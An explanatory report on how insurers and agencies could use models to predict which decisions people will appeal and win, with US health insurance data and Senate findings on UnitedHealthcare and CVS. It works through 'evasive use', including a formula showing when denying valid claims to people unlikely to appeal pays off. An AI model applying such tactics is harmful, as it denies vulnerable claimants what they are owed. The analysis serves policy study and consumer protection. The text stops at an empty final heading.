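# AI systems that predict and avoid successful challenges to their decisions

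## How do people challenge automated decisions, and what do appeals reveal?

Health insurers, online platforms and benefit agencies make millions of decisions a year about which care to cover, which content to remove and who receives support. Software makes a growing share of these decisions or advises the people who make them. People can often appeal a decision that goes against them, which gives the institution a record of who appealed and who won. The institution can train a model on that record to predict which new decisions people will contest and which ones a reviewer would reverse. These predictions can help it fix mistakes early. They can also help it identify people who won't object, so that mistakes in their cases would have no consequences for the institution. There is little public evidence of either use, and much of the debate is about what institutions could do, or would profit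 from doing, rather than what they have been shown to do.

A challenge is any formal attempt to get a decision changed: an internal appeal, a complaint, an independent review or a court case.

### From notice to court

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes the usual path for challenging a government department's decision in Australia, where a developed body of law allows such challenges. When a department refuses a claim for a welfare benefit, it notifies the claimant and explains how to seek a review. The claimant can also ask for a statement of reasons, which should contain the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasoning. The usual next step is an internal review, in which the same agency looks at the case again. After that, a tribunal may hear the case if legislation gives it that power, and it can reconsider the facts and replace the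 agency's decision with its own. The last step is a court, which considers only whether the agency decided lawfully. If the agency did not, the court sends the case back, and the agency may refuse the claim again as long as it does so lawfully.

American health insurance has similar stages of appeal, but the outside ones cover fewer kinds of decisions. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a survey with focus groups published in 2026, describes John, a man in his early sixties who had surgery on both shoulders a year apart. His insurer paid for physical therapy after the first operation but refused it after the second. John planned to have his therapist resubmit the request with a better case. An insurer must reconsider a denial when a patient appeals, and if it still refuses, the patient may have a right to review by an independent third party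 whose ruling binds the insurer. But federal rules limit this outside review to denials based on medical necessity, which by one estimate make up about 5% of all denials. The plan is also allowed to hire the reviewers, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

An appeal on a social media platform may end after one step. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 users about the removal of their posts and similar measures, 230 of whom had appealed. Many found no instructions for appealing, and some never got an answer. European data protection law gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to have a human intervene. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) note in *Conceptualising Contestability* that guidance on this right points to a review within the same company but does not specify how the company should carry it out.

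A right of appeal is of little use to people who cannot find out why they lost. The Houston school district used a statistical system to score its teachers and ended some contracts based on the scores. The company behind the system treated its method as a trade secret. Twelve teachers and their union sued, arguing that nobody could meaningfully dispute a score without this information. Lyons and colleagues report that the argument succeeded.

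### What appeals are for

The most obvious purpose of an appeal is to correct the decision, so that the patient gets the treatment, the claimant gets the money, or the post goes back up. The correction often comes late. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, nearly 80% of people who had contested a refusal to approve care in advance and received an answer had waited two weeks or more for it. Of everyone who was refused such approval, 28% said a health problem got worse as a result.

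Appeals can also show an institution where its process goes wrong. Kerri Balbone, chief revenue officer of an Illinois medical group, told Bloomberg that about 60% of the appeals her practice won involved administrative problems, such as missing records, rather than medical disputes (cited in Potter 2026, *Half of Denials Get Reversed*). An insurer that found the same pattern in its own files would do better to fix its paperwork than to rewrite its clinical criteria. Individual appeals don't reveal every fault, though. If an algorithm treats one group slightly worse than another, each decision may look defensible, and the bias will appear only across thousands of cases. Lyons and colleagues therefore consider audits and bodies such as an ombudsman necessary alongside individual appeals.

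Appeals can also deter careless decisions, because people take more care when they expect someone to check their work. Some indirect evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of those on Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. When one of these plans upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Plans in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and plans sold on the marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act (ACA) have no such automatic step. According to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, the inspector general of the US health department has suggested that the prospect of outside review leads Medicare Advantage plans to look harder at their denials on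 first appeal, which may help explain why they reverse more of them than the other plans do. This is a conjecture, since the programmes differ in many other ways. Even if it is right, the extra care comes only after somebody has appealed, so a plan could still be careless with its first decision.

Finally, some rulings affect more than the person who brought the case. In common-law countries such as the United States and Australia, an appellate court's decision binds the courts below it when the same point comes up again, so one claimant's win can force an agency to change how it treats everyone in the same position. An insurer's reversal of its own denial sets no such precedent. John would get his physical therapy, but the rule or model that refused it would stay in use. An institution that concedes before judgment therefore has to grant only that one claim and can keep its practice.

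### Why an unchallenged decision may still be wrong

The merits of a case are the facts and rules that ought to settle it, regardless of who the person is or how likely they are to object. A denial is wrongful if a competent reviewer with the full file would reverse it, even if nobody behaved badly. For example, if a doctor's office forgot to attach a scan, the insurer may have had good reason to refuse, but the denial is still wrongful in this sense because the full file supports the patient.

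For a group of adverse decisions, the appeal rate is the share that people appeal, and the overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. For a single case, before anyone has acted on it, appeal propensity is the estimated probability that the person will challenge an adverse decision, and overturn probability is the estimated probability that a reviewer would reverse the decision if the case came to review. One probability can be high when the other is low. A retired lawyer with a hopeless claim may be almost certain to appeal but very unlikely to win, and a patient with an excellent claim may never appeal because they are too ill to open the post.

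Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and reviewers overturn 80. If the reviewers got every case right, 80 of the appealed denials were wrongful and 20 were sound. Nobody has examined the other 900, and any number of them could be wrongful. From the appeals alone, we can conclude only that between 80 and 980 of the 1,000 denials were wrongful, or 8% to 98%.

If people appeal a share *a* of denials and reviewers reverse a share *r* of those appeals, the share of all denials that were wrongful lies between *a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*). The width of this range is 1 − *a*, so only a higher appeal rate narrows it. A higher overturn rate moves the whole range up.

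The 80% can't be assumed to apply to the other 900 cases, because the people who gave up may not have had cases as strong as those who appealed. Their cases may well be weaker, since patients and doctors tend to spend their effort where they expect to win. But if people drop out because they lack time, money or information, their cases could be just as strong. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, makes a similar leap. Because patients win about half their appeals, he concludes that at least half of the treatment insurers avoid covering when people give up was medically necessary. For the same reason, a low appeal rate doesn't prove that most denials were right. Determining how many were wrong requires reviewing a sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

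### How often Americans appeal, and how often they win

Federal reporting rules make US health insurance a good source of data. Much of it concerns prior authorization, the requirement that a doctor get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) finds that the insurers fully or partly refused about 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions under appeal. About 3.6 million refusals went unappealed, so the formula can only place the wrongful share somewhere between 9% and 98%.

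Appeal and reversal rates vary widely between insurers. Members of Kaiser plans appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51% of the time, while those in CVS plans appealed 19.9%. Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals its members appealed. Rates also vary by type of care. For stays in skilled nursing facilities, the inspector general found that patients appealed 18% of denials and that insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

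Other counts look quite different. KFF also collected the figures that large insurers had to publish for 2025, and Bloomberg analysed the same kind of data for five big companies. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills that arrive after treatment, for plans sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov. The Commonwealth Fund asked patients directly.

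| Source | What it counts | Denied | Appealed | Result of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% reversed, fully or partly |
| KFF | Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, standard requests, 2025 | 12% | not published | 67% reversed |
| KFF | Medicaid managed care, same basis | 14% | not published | 47% reversed |
| KFF | ACA marketplace, same basis | 18% | not published | 43% reversed |
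| Bloomberg, via Potter | Five insurers, all three programmes, 2025 | over 10% in most plans | not given | about half reversed, nine in ten in some plans |
| KFF | ACA marketplace, in-network bills after care, 2024 | 19% | under 1% | 34% reversed |
| Commonwealth Fund | Privately insured adults, denials in the past year | 21% of adults | about half | 30% of those refused advance approval got the recommended care; 33% of those refused payment got a lower bill |

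Much of the disagreement arises because the sources count different things. A refusal before treatment stops care that a doctor has just ordered, so both doctor and patient have a reason to appeal. The 85 million in-network claims that marketplace insurers denied in 2024 are more varied. Insurers cited medical necessity for only 5% of those denials. They cited administrative reasons for 25%, a category that includes late claims and duplicates, and there is little reason to appeal the denial of a duplicate.

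The Commonwealth Fund counted people rather than bills, so a person who disputed one of six refused bills counts as having appealed. This raises the share who appealed. People also probably remember the denials that hurt them and leave out those they never noticed, which would raise the share further. The Fund's success rates are lower partly because it separates outcomes that other sources may combine. For example, another quarter of those who contested a refusal of advance approval got approval for a different kind of care, which is neither a clear win nor a clear loss.

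Bloomberg's figure of "about half" pools Medicare, Medicaid and marketplace plans, and it falls within the range of KFF's three separate averages for the same year. The Medicare Advantage overturn rates of 81% for 2024 and 67% for 2025 were measured too differently to establish a trend. The 2024 figure covers all insurers and includes partial reversals, while the 2025 figure covers standard requests at the six largest insurers, weighted by enrolment, and excludes prescription drugs. The 2025 rules do not require insurers to report how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reports a 0% overturn rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

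The term "overturn rate" means different things in different studies. *Variation in medical claim denials*, a 2026 study of insurance claims, reports an overturn rate of 60.8% for Medicare Advantage bills for professional services. In the same data, the denial rate falls from 10.5% initially to 4.1% in the end, so the 60.8% must be a share of all denied claims, not just those appealed.

### Who does not appeal

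Many people do not know they can challenge a decision. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers, and 34% of marketplace enrollees, believed they had a legal right to appeal a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, people who did not appeal a denial often doubted that they had a right to, did not know whom to contact, or thought it would make no difference. Of the 245 social media users who told Myers West they had chosen not to appeal, some did not know how and others expected no reply.

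People often underestimate their chances of winning an appeal. About half of appeals succeed, yet most respondents to a survey described in *How Prior Authorization Drives Inequality in Health Care* guessed that insurers reverse a denial less than 20% of the time. Yaver's *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024) finds that patients who underestimated the odds were less likely to appeal their own denials. It also attributes many unappealed denials to the effort and strain of appealing.

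Poorer patients are also less likely to appeal. Research published by the Scholars Strategy Network associates each $25,000 less in annual household income with a 3-percentage-point lower propensity to appeal, so a patient on $25,000 a year is 9 points less likely to appeal than one on $100,000. The findings on race are mixed. Michal Horný and Alex Hoagland studied 51,299 denied claims of privately insured adults from 2017 to 2019, and Medical Economics (2025) reports that patients from marginalised racial and ethnic groups generally contested fewer denials than white patients but won more often when they did. This would be expected if obstacles stopped them from appealing all but their strongest cases. Yaver, however, found that Black patients on Medicaid were less likely to win. The two studies cover different insurance programmes, so both results may be true.

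Often the doctor's office, rather than the patient, decides whether to resubmit a denied claim. Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024), in *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, followed 1.5 million privately insured patients through screenings and check-ups that the law generally makes free. Doctors resubmitted only 32.4% of the denied claims. Patients with household incomes under $30,000 had 43% higher odds of a denial than those with $100,000 or more, after adjustment for insurer, location and type of service. The people who face the most denials are thus also among the least likely to contest them, and a model trained only on appeals will learn from few of their cases.

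## How can a model forecast challenges, and what can be done with the forecast?

To forecast what will follow a denial, an institution has to estimate separately whether the person will challenge it, whether the challenge would succeed, how much it would cost to handle, and whether a lawyer will take part. Each estimate needs different data. A model that predicts whether the person is right will also lead to different decisions than one that predicts whether they will object.

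### What a model can predict

*Claim Level Analytics* (Lettofsky and Gross, 2017), a set of actuarial slides, lists events in the life of an insurance claim that an insurer could model. It has separate entries for the chance that a claimant sues ("litigation propensity") and the chance of winning the lawsuit. The slides don't show that any insurer had built such models.

Both entries are yes-or-no events, and the slides propose a standard method, binomial regression, for each. The modeller supplies past cases with their features and a record of whether the event happened. The method gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. In Lettofsky and Gross's example, someone who studied for 300 hours before a second attempt at an exam has a predicted 56.5% chance of passing without flash cards and 80.1% with them. The same method estimates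 appeal propensity if the modeller uses a record of earlier complaints in place of flash cards and predicts appealing instead of passing.

Appeal propensity is the easiest of these targets to learn because, once the deadline for appeals has passed, the institution knows for every denial whether the person appealed. The useful features describe the person as much as the case. For example, income is useful because poorer patients appeal less. Lettofsky and Gross's list of data for claims models also includes the claimant's credit information, location and social data, the notes of the staff who handled the claim, and earlier claims by the same person.

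The probability that a denial will be overturned depends more on the diagnosis, treatment, policy terms and evidence in the file. Estimating it also requires a record of how reviewers ruled, which exists only for denials that people appealed.

A cost model needs records of staff time, reviewers' fees and legal bills. The average cost can be misleading because most challenges cost little and a few end in court. Lettofsky and Gross give the example of a claim with an 80% chance of costing nothing and a 20% chance of costing $100,000. Its expected cost is $20,000, so an insurer that sends every claim with an expected cost under $25,000 to junior staff would send them this one too, despite the risk of a much larger cost. Their sorting system therefore combines several models, including separate ones that estimate the chance that a claim will exceed $25,000 or $250,000.

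Predicting whether a lawyer will appear is useful mainly because it changes the other estimates. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, studied disability hearings from 2007 to 2015 and found that judges awarded benefits to claimants with a representative at nearly three times the rate of those without one. Some of the gap may exist because representatives take the claims they expect to win. But if representation itself helps, a claimant with a representative has a better chance of reversal than someone with an equally strong claim and no representative, and a model that predicts outcomes accurately will reproduce that difference.

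### Learning only from people who appealed

Even a little background about a case can help predict whether an appeal will overturn a denial. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) used 73,987 descriptions of appeals that patients in New York and California had taken to independent reviewers. Many descriptions included the reviewer's reasoning, which could have revealed the outcome to a model trained on them. In 1,000 of the descriptions, Gartner marked by hand the background that a patient would have known before appealing, then trained a small language model to extract the same kind of passage from the rest. The best prediction model was right about 74% of the time on cases it had not seen, compared with 53% for always guessing that the denial would stand.

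The model had only a brief account of each case. An insurer has the medical records, the contract and its own history of reversals, so it could probably make more accurate predictions. Gartner intended the work for patients and regulators. A regulator could, for instance, require faster review of denials that are likely to be overturned. Gartner also warned that companies could misuse such models to save money, and that the models predict the expected result of an appeal, which may differ from the appropriate one.

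Every case in Gartner's data had reached an outside reviewer, so the data contained no direct evidence about denials that patients accepted. Statisticians call this a problem of selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. A lender, for example, sees whether people repay only if it gave them a loan. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists medical testing, hiring, credit and social media moderation among the fields where researchers have found the problem. A case enters appeals records only if the institution denies the claim and the person then appeals.

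More data of the same kind may make the model worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a deliberately extreme case, which is easiest to picture as lending. Nine-tenths of the applicants belong to one group and a tenth to another, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, which cannot be negative. At zero it rates both groups equally, and larger values favour the small group. With complete information, the best setting is zero. But if the number is even slightly positive, the lender accepts only the small group, sees that everyone in it repays, and retrains the model on those results. Retraining pushes the number to its maximum, the furthest possible from the correct setting. The lender becomes increasingly confident that the large group would default, and gets no evidence to the contrary because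 it never lends to them.

Something similar could happen with appeals. If only patients whose doctors help them appeal, a model may associate that help with winning and treat the other denials as sound. The usual correction gives extra weight to the observed cases that most resemble the missing ones, but this cannot work if no patient without a doctor's help ever appealed. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the data record every relevant fact. They propose filling some of the gaps using decisions that experts make consistently. This is risky for an insurer, since its claims staff may consistently make the same mistake.

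Valdrighi and colleagues instead suggest setting a lowest and highest plausible probability for each case whose outcome is missing, then training the model against the worst case within those limits. In their lending simulations, this worked nearly as well as training with every outcome known. But the method needs reasonably narrow limits. Without outside knowledge, the range runs from 0 to 1, as it does for unappealed denials until someone reviews a sample of them.

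### What an institution can do with a forecast

An institution can use these forecasts in three ways. Corrective use means fixing likely errors whether or not the person would appeal. Selective correction means fixing them only where the institution expects a challenge. Evasive use means choosing the decision, the amount, the timing or the notice so that a wrong decision goes unchallenged. Most available actions can serve any of these purposes, depending on which forecast triggers them.

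The most direct response to a forecast of reversal is to **change the decision**. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) uses this approach in the two main federal disability programmes, which it runs. State agencies make the first decision on each claim. According to the SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026), a predictive model then selects denials that have the features of past errors, and federal staff check them. The state agency must correct every deficiency they find. This is corrective use, because the claimant doesn't have to appeal. The SSA publishes the share of reviewed denials that turn into awards, which covers cases that appeal statistics leave out. That share doesn't represent all denials, because the model is designed to select doubtful ones.

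The programme is small. The law requires the agency to check at least half of certain approvals before payment starts, but the agency can choose whether to check denials. According to the speaker's notes in Ortis (2025), *National Organization of Social Security Claimants Representative Conference*, it reviews denials because of a concern that it was looking only for wrongful approvals. In April 2025, about 1,000 denial reviews were waiting, compared with about 5,900 approval reviews.

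When a denial looks likely to be overturned because a document is missing, the institution can **gather the evidence** before it decides. A phone call about the missing record would have helped the Illinois medical group that won so many appeals over paperwork. An insurer that makes this call for every doubtful file is correcting its errors, but the correction is selective if it calls only the practices that usually appeal.

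An institution can also **send the case to a person**, or to a more senior one. Claims Journal (2014) reported that the insurer Zurich used its injury claims model to match each claim with suitably experienced staff. Routing claims by difficulty directs skill to where it is needed, but if an institution routed them by how likely people are to appeal, it would give careful attention to those who complain and leave the rest to software.

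An institution deciding how much to pay can **adjust the amount**. Several settlements are often defensible for the same injury, so an insurer could offer each claimant the least that claimant will take. EIOPA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021), a report by experts advising the European insurance supervisor, says insurers should not be allowed to do this. The experts argue that people with the same injury and the same policy should not receive materially different sums, so they object to AI systems that use behavioural data to estimate a claimant's "willingness to accept" an offer. They wanted to prevent the practice and did not document an insurer using it.

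The **timing and wording of the notice** affect whether people object at all. A patient can see how to win from a letter that names the missing document, but may give up after reading one that cites a policy clause. EIOPA's experts note that people may be unable to challenge wrong decisions when an opaque model made them and nobody can explain why. Poor explanations can also lower the chance of reversal, since a patient who doesn't know the reason for a denial can't send the evidence that would answer it. In the same report, the experts call the need for escalation an important measure of how well claims models work. But escalations fall both when decisions get better and when people understand them too poorly to complain.

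Another option is to **choose an action that carries a weaker right of appeal, or none**. When an American health insurer can plausibly give an administrative reason for a refusal instead of a medical one, doing so also avoids outside review. Choosing the reason for that purpose would be evasive use even if each reason were technically true. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) calls on insurers to offer adequate redress to customers harmed by an AI system, but it interprets existing law and creates no new requirements.

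Finally, the institution can **concede early**. In a procedure called informal remand, Social Security Administration staff pick out appeals with a strong likelihood of reversal and return them, before any hearing, to the agency that denied the claim. The hearing still goes ahead unless that agency now decides fully in the claimant's favour, according to the Social Security Administration's *Informal Remand (IR) Cases to the Disability Determination Services (DDS)* (2023). Instructions from the Social Security Administration (2008) also tell the agency to return the case without a decision if it could award only part of the claim, so it can't use a partial award to end the appeal. Informal remand spares claimants with strong cases a long wait, but it helps only those who have already appealed.

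Other early concessions require the other party to give something up. HHS, the US health department, described a proposal under which a liability insurer could, within 180 days of a malpractice claim, offer to pay the patient's economic loss and reasonable legal fees but nothing for pain and suffering. In the cases HHS examined, the average payment was $434,000, of which an estimated $124,000 was for economic loss. Patients would get money sooner and with less risk. The insurer could use a forecast of which patients would otherwise hold out for the full amount to decide whom to approach.

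### What a denial is worth to an institution that cares only about money

The incentive behind evasive use can be written as a short formula. Suppose a claim is worth *V*. Approving it costs the institution *V*, and denying it saves *V* if nobody objects. With probability *a* the person appeals, and the institution spends *c* on handling the appeal. If there is an appeal, the reviewer reverses the denial with probability *w*. The institution then has to pay *V* after all, plus a penalty *k* that stands for fines, interest and any other cost of losing. The chance of both an appeal and a reversal is *a* × *w*, so compared with approving the claim:

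**expected gain from denial = *V* − *a*·*c* − *a*·*w*·(*V* + *k*)**

In an invented example, two patients, Ruth and Daniel, have the same policy, illness and evidence. Each needs a $16,000 treatment, and a reviewer would reverse a denial of either claim 95% of the time. Handling an appeal costs the insurer $500, and losing one brings a $5,000 penalty. Ruth, a retired lawyer, has a 90% chance of appealing, while Daniel, who is too ill to open his post, has a 5% chance.

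If the institution denies Daniel's claim, it expects to spend $25 on handling an appeal and about $998 on reversal (5% × 95% × $21,000). Its expected net gain is about $14,978. For Ruth, the expected costs are $450 and $17,955, so it would expect to lose about $2,405 by denying her claim. An institution that follows the formula approves Ruth's treatment and refuses Daniel's, even though their medical cases are the same.

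Denial stops being profitable when *a* reaches *V* / (*c* + *w*·(*V* + *k*)), which is about 78% here. To profit from this, the institution needs only a model good enough to predict whether a person's chance of appealing is above or below 78%, not the exact chance. When so few people appeal, most will be well below that threshold.

The formula can also lead an institution to pay people it owes nothing. Suppose Ruth claims $400 she isn't owed, with a 5% chance of reversal and the same costs. Denying the claim would lose the institution about $293 more on average than paying it, because her appeal would probably cost more to handle than the claim is worth.

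Denying Ruth's $16,000 claim becomes profitable on average, even though she will almost certainly appeal, if the institution can concede as soon as she does. Suppose conceding costs $100 in paperwork and carries no penalty. With a 90% chance of appeal, the institution's expected gain from denying the claim is $16,000 − 90% × $16,100, or $1,510. A partial offer can also make it profitable to withhold money, even with the original costs and penalty. If the institution pays Ruth $12,000 and this lowers her chance of appealing to 30%, it gains $1,285 on average from withholding the other $4,000.

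Real institutions have other reasons to pay valid claims. Customers may leave, staff may refuse to take part, and a regulator or court may punish a pattern of denials far more severely than a single one. The formula shows only which decision would be most profitable on one claim, and an insurer whose decisions fit the formula isn't necessarily using it.

### Larger penalties and easier appeals

Raising the penalty makes wrongful denial less attractive, but it protects Ruth long before it protects Daniel.

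| Penalty for a reversal | Appeal propensity at which denial stops paying | Expected gain from denying Daniel (5%) | Expected gain from denying Ruth (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | never | $15,215 | $1,870 |
| $5,000 | 78% | $14,978 | −$2,405 |
| $50,000 | 25% | $12,840 | −$40,880 |
| $350,000 | about 5% | −$1,410 | −$297,380 |

If there is no penalty, the institution gains by denying both claims, because at worst it usually just has to pay what it already owed. A modest penalty makes it profitable to deny only Daniel's claim and approve the other patient's. Denying Daniel's claim remains profitable until the penalty reaches about $320,000, twenty times the value of the treatment. A penalty that large would also lead an honest insurer to approve doubtful claims, for fear of being penalized for a mistake.

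Penalties can also affect how people behave. US states have allowed policyholders to sue an insurer for bad faith, meaning a breach of its duty to deal with them fairly, and such a suit can cost the insurer far more than the original claim. Asmat and Tennyson (2016), in *Tort Liability and Settlement Failure*, studied car insurance claims from the 1970s to the 1990s, as this area of law was developing across the states. They estimate that the liability raised the likelihood of a trial by over 20% for an average claim. A trial means that the two sides failed to settle, so this doesn't measure how many people objected in the first place, but it does suggest that *a*, *c* and *k* can't be treated as independent. A claimant who could collect part of the penalty has more reason to fight, and the insurer's legal costs rise as well.

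Making appeals easier raises *a* directly. If Daniel's chance of appealing rises from 5% to 20%, the gain from denying his claim falls from $14,978 to $11,910. At 50%, the gain is still $5,775. Combining easier appeals with a penalty works better than either change alone. With a 25% chance of appealing and a $50,000 penalty, the gain is only $200.

Software may bring some of this about. PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* describes patients turning to AI for help with appeals. Drugmakers are also starting to pay for appeals. Claimable, a company that uses AI to prepare them, has signed deals with four drugmakers to appeal for patients, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. A drugmaker loses a sale whenever an insurer refuses its branded drug, so it has a reason to fund the appeal. Nobody has the same reason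 to fund an appeal over a cheap generic or physical therapy. The likelihood of an appeal could therefore rise sharply for some treatments and stay low for others, and an insurer's model would learn the difference from the insurer's records.

### Why predicting reversals differs from predicting appeals

A model that estimates only overturn probability cannot distinguish Ruth's claim from Daniel's. If the institution sends every proposed denial with an overturn probability above 50% to a careful reviewer, both claims will be reviewed and both patients will probably get their treatment. The Social Security Administration checks denials in broadly this way. It selects them by likelihood of error, and the claimant's persistence has no stated role.

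Leaving out appeal propensity guarantees only that the two patients are treated alike. An institution that cares only about money can use the average appeal rate for everyone. At 11.5%, the appeal rate for Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, the expected gain from denying the $16,000 claim is about $13,648, so the institution would deny both Ruth's and Daniel's claims, even knowing from its own model that both denials were probably wrong. Its response to a 95% overturn probability depends on whether its rule is to fix likely errors or to maximise the expected gain.

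A forecast of appeals can also help an institution correct its mistakes. An honest institution with limited staff could use both estimates to decide which denials to check first, starting with those that look wrong and are unlikely to be contested. Ruth's appeal would probably expose the mistake in her case anyway. Daniel's denial will stand unless someone checks it, so the 5% forecast that makes him profitable to refuse is also a good reason to review his file first.

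Overturn probability can also be a proxy for facts about the person. If people with lawyers win more often, a model trained on past outcomes may give Ruth a higher overturn probability than Daniel even though their cases have equal merit. Removing the lawyer from the data may not help if income or postcode predicts who hires one. Gartner declined to train a model to predict which appeals deserve to succeed, because past outcomes contain biases that the data cannot correct. Such a model would instead need labels from competent reviewers who had read the full file and did not know who had appealed or who had a lawyer.

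## What have insurers been shown to do?

The closest thing on record to a health insurer forecasting who will appeal is a pair of meetings at UnitedHealthcare in December 2022 and January 2023. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, revealed the meetings. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The report focuses on post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that patients may need after leaving hospital. This care is expensive, and in 2022 UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused requests for it about three times as often as requests in general.

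### The UnitedHealthcare workgroup

On December 7, 2022, a group of UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss how machine learning might help at naviHealth, a sister company that manages post-acute care. In an email, a director of clinical value described the group's goal as "making the correct decision early in the process" to avoid an appeal and a reversal. The group had discussed collecting better clinical information when a request first arrives, and using data on past appeals to identify cases that might lead to an appeal and act on them earlier.

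At a follow-up meeting on January 9, 2023, participants noted that the company was facing many appeals over post-acute care and losing many of them. Much of the discussion was about how doctors submitted requests. About 15% of naviHealth's requests still came through UnitedHealthcare's general website for doctors. naviHealth's own system took doctors through a checklist, so staff rarely had to chase missing information, and a project to join the two systems was under way. At the end, participants raised a question for later: whether the company could apply machine learning to past appeals, compare them with the original requests and flag similar new cases. The aim would be to learn what was driving appeals and what reviewers could do to "change the outcome of the appeal".

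The emails record a discussion about predicting appeals, but nobody in them describes a finished model, a test or a decision to build one. The Senate staff don't report that UnitedHealthcare ever used such a model, though many news accounts give the impression that it had a working system. The staff write in their executive summary that the group explored predicting which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed, but the emails they quote don't mention a separate forecast of success.

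The staff infer that the company may have wanted to correct the denials it expected people to appeal, rather than wrongful denials in general, which would be selective correction. The emails' wording gives this some support, because they describe the cases to be flagged as likely appeals, not likely mistakes. But an insurer learns about many of its mistakes from the appeals it loses, so a team that wanted to find every wrongful denial would probably start with the same data. A model built from that data would tend to find patients who resembled past appellants and miss the others, whether or not anyone on the team intended it. The talk of checklists counts against the staff's inference, since a better form helps every patient whose doctor fills it in.

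The phrase about changing the outcome of appeals is just as ambiguous. An insurer can lose fewer appeals by approving good requests at the start or by documenting its denials more thoroughly. Thorough documentation is fine when a denial is right, but it makes a wrong denial harder to overturn.

UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while its refusal rate for all requests barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. The workgroup's discussions at its December 2022 meeting came too late to explain the rise in post-acute denials.

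The Senate staff point to earlier changes. In spring 2021 a company committee considered a model that sorted requests into those software could approve at once and those that needed a human reviewer. In early tests, reviews became faster and reviewers denied more requests. According to the minutes, denials rose because reviewers found evidence against approval that the original review had missed. If so, some of the extra denials were sound. The committee tentatively approved the model. At about the same time, the company was handing post-acute care over to naviHealth. Neither change required predicting who would challenge a denial.

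### What CVS modelled

CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, planned to forecast appeals almost three years before the UnitedHealthcare meetings. The ability to predict how many appeals its denials would generate was a "top priority" in an internal presentation from March 2020. CVS had already gathered the data and intended to have a first version of the model ready the next month, but the Senate subcommittee reports that the company never used it.

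An insurer can forecast how many appeals it will receive without being able to tell which patients will appeal. If it expects 10,000 appeals in the spring, it knows how many staff to hire, and it can estimate how much a stricter rule would save after some patients win their money back.

CVS built a model that estimated the probability that it would approve a request for an inpatient stay. It trained the model on requests from 2017 and most of 2018, then tested it on requests from the following seven months. CVS wanted software to approve the requests most likely to be approved and leave the rest to staff. Each automatic approval saves staff time, but occasionally the software approves a request that staff think should have been refused, and CVS pays for the stay. CVS called these approvals mistakes. It ran the test requests through the model twice, with a different cut-off for automatic approval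 each time.

| Setting | What the software approves | "Mistake" rate | Net result for Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize savings | Requests where the saving in staff time is always greater than the expected cost of mistakes | 1.5% | about $3.6 million saved |
| Maximize automatic approvals | Requests up to the point where the two are equal | 2.1% | over $400,000 lost |

The looser setting cost over $8 million more in mistaken approvals. Its net result was only about $4 million worse, so it must also have saved roughly $4 million more in staff time. It would have given more patients immediate approval, at a net loss of less than a dollar per request across nearly half a million requests.

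CVS preferred the setting that saved more money, though it told the Senate staff that it kept trying to approve more cases automatically. The model was least useful for post-acute care, where 5.2% of automatic approvals counted as mistakes, compared with 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. In one presentation, the suggested rate of automatic approval was 12.2% for Medicare Advantage admissions overall but only 2.0% for post-acute ones. CVS finally began using the model in May 2023, but only for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy.

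This model could not deny care, and it did not estimate who would appeal. It is still revealing because the comparison between the two settings counted the cost of wrongful approvals but not of wrongful denials. If a reviewer had refused a stay that the patient could have won on appeal, the model would have learned that similar requests were doubtful and left them for staff to examine, unless CVS corrected its records for such cases. If the patient never appealed, there would have been no correction to record.

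By CVS's own figures, denials saved it far more than automation would. In October 2022 it estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient requests would save at most $13.3 million in staff time, or about $76 each. Its 225,000 denials of such requests had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. Many of those denials may have been correct, but a company that saves as much from one denial as from 145 automatic approvals has a strong financial reason to keep denying, whether or not it can forecast appeals. Earlier that year CVS had shelved a plan to require advance approval less often, because the plan would have reduced its savings too much.

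### Humana's denial letters

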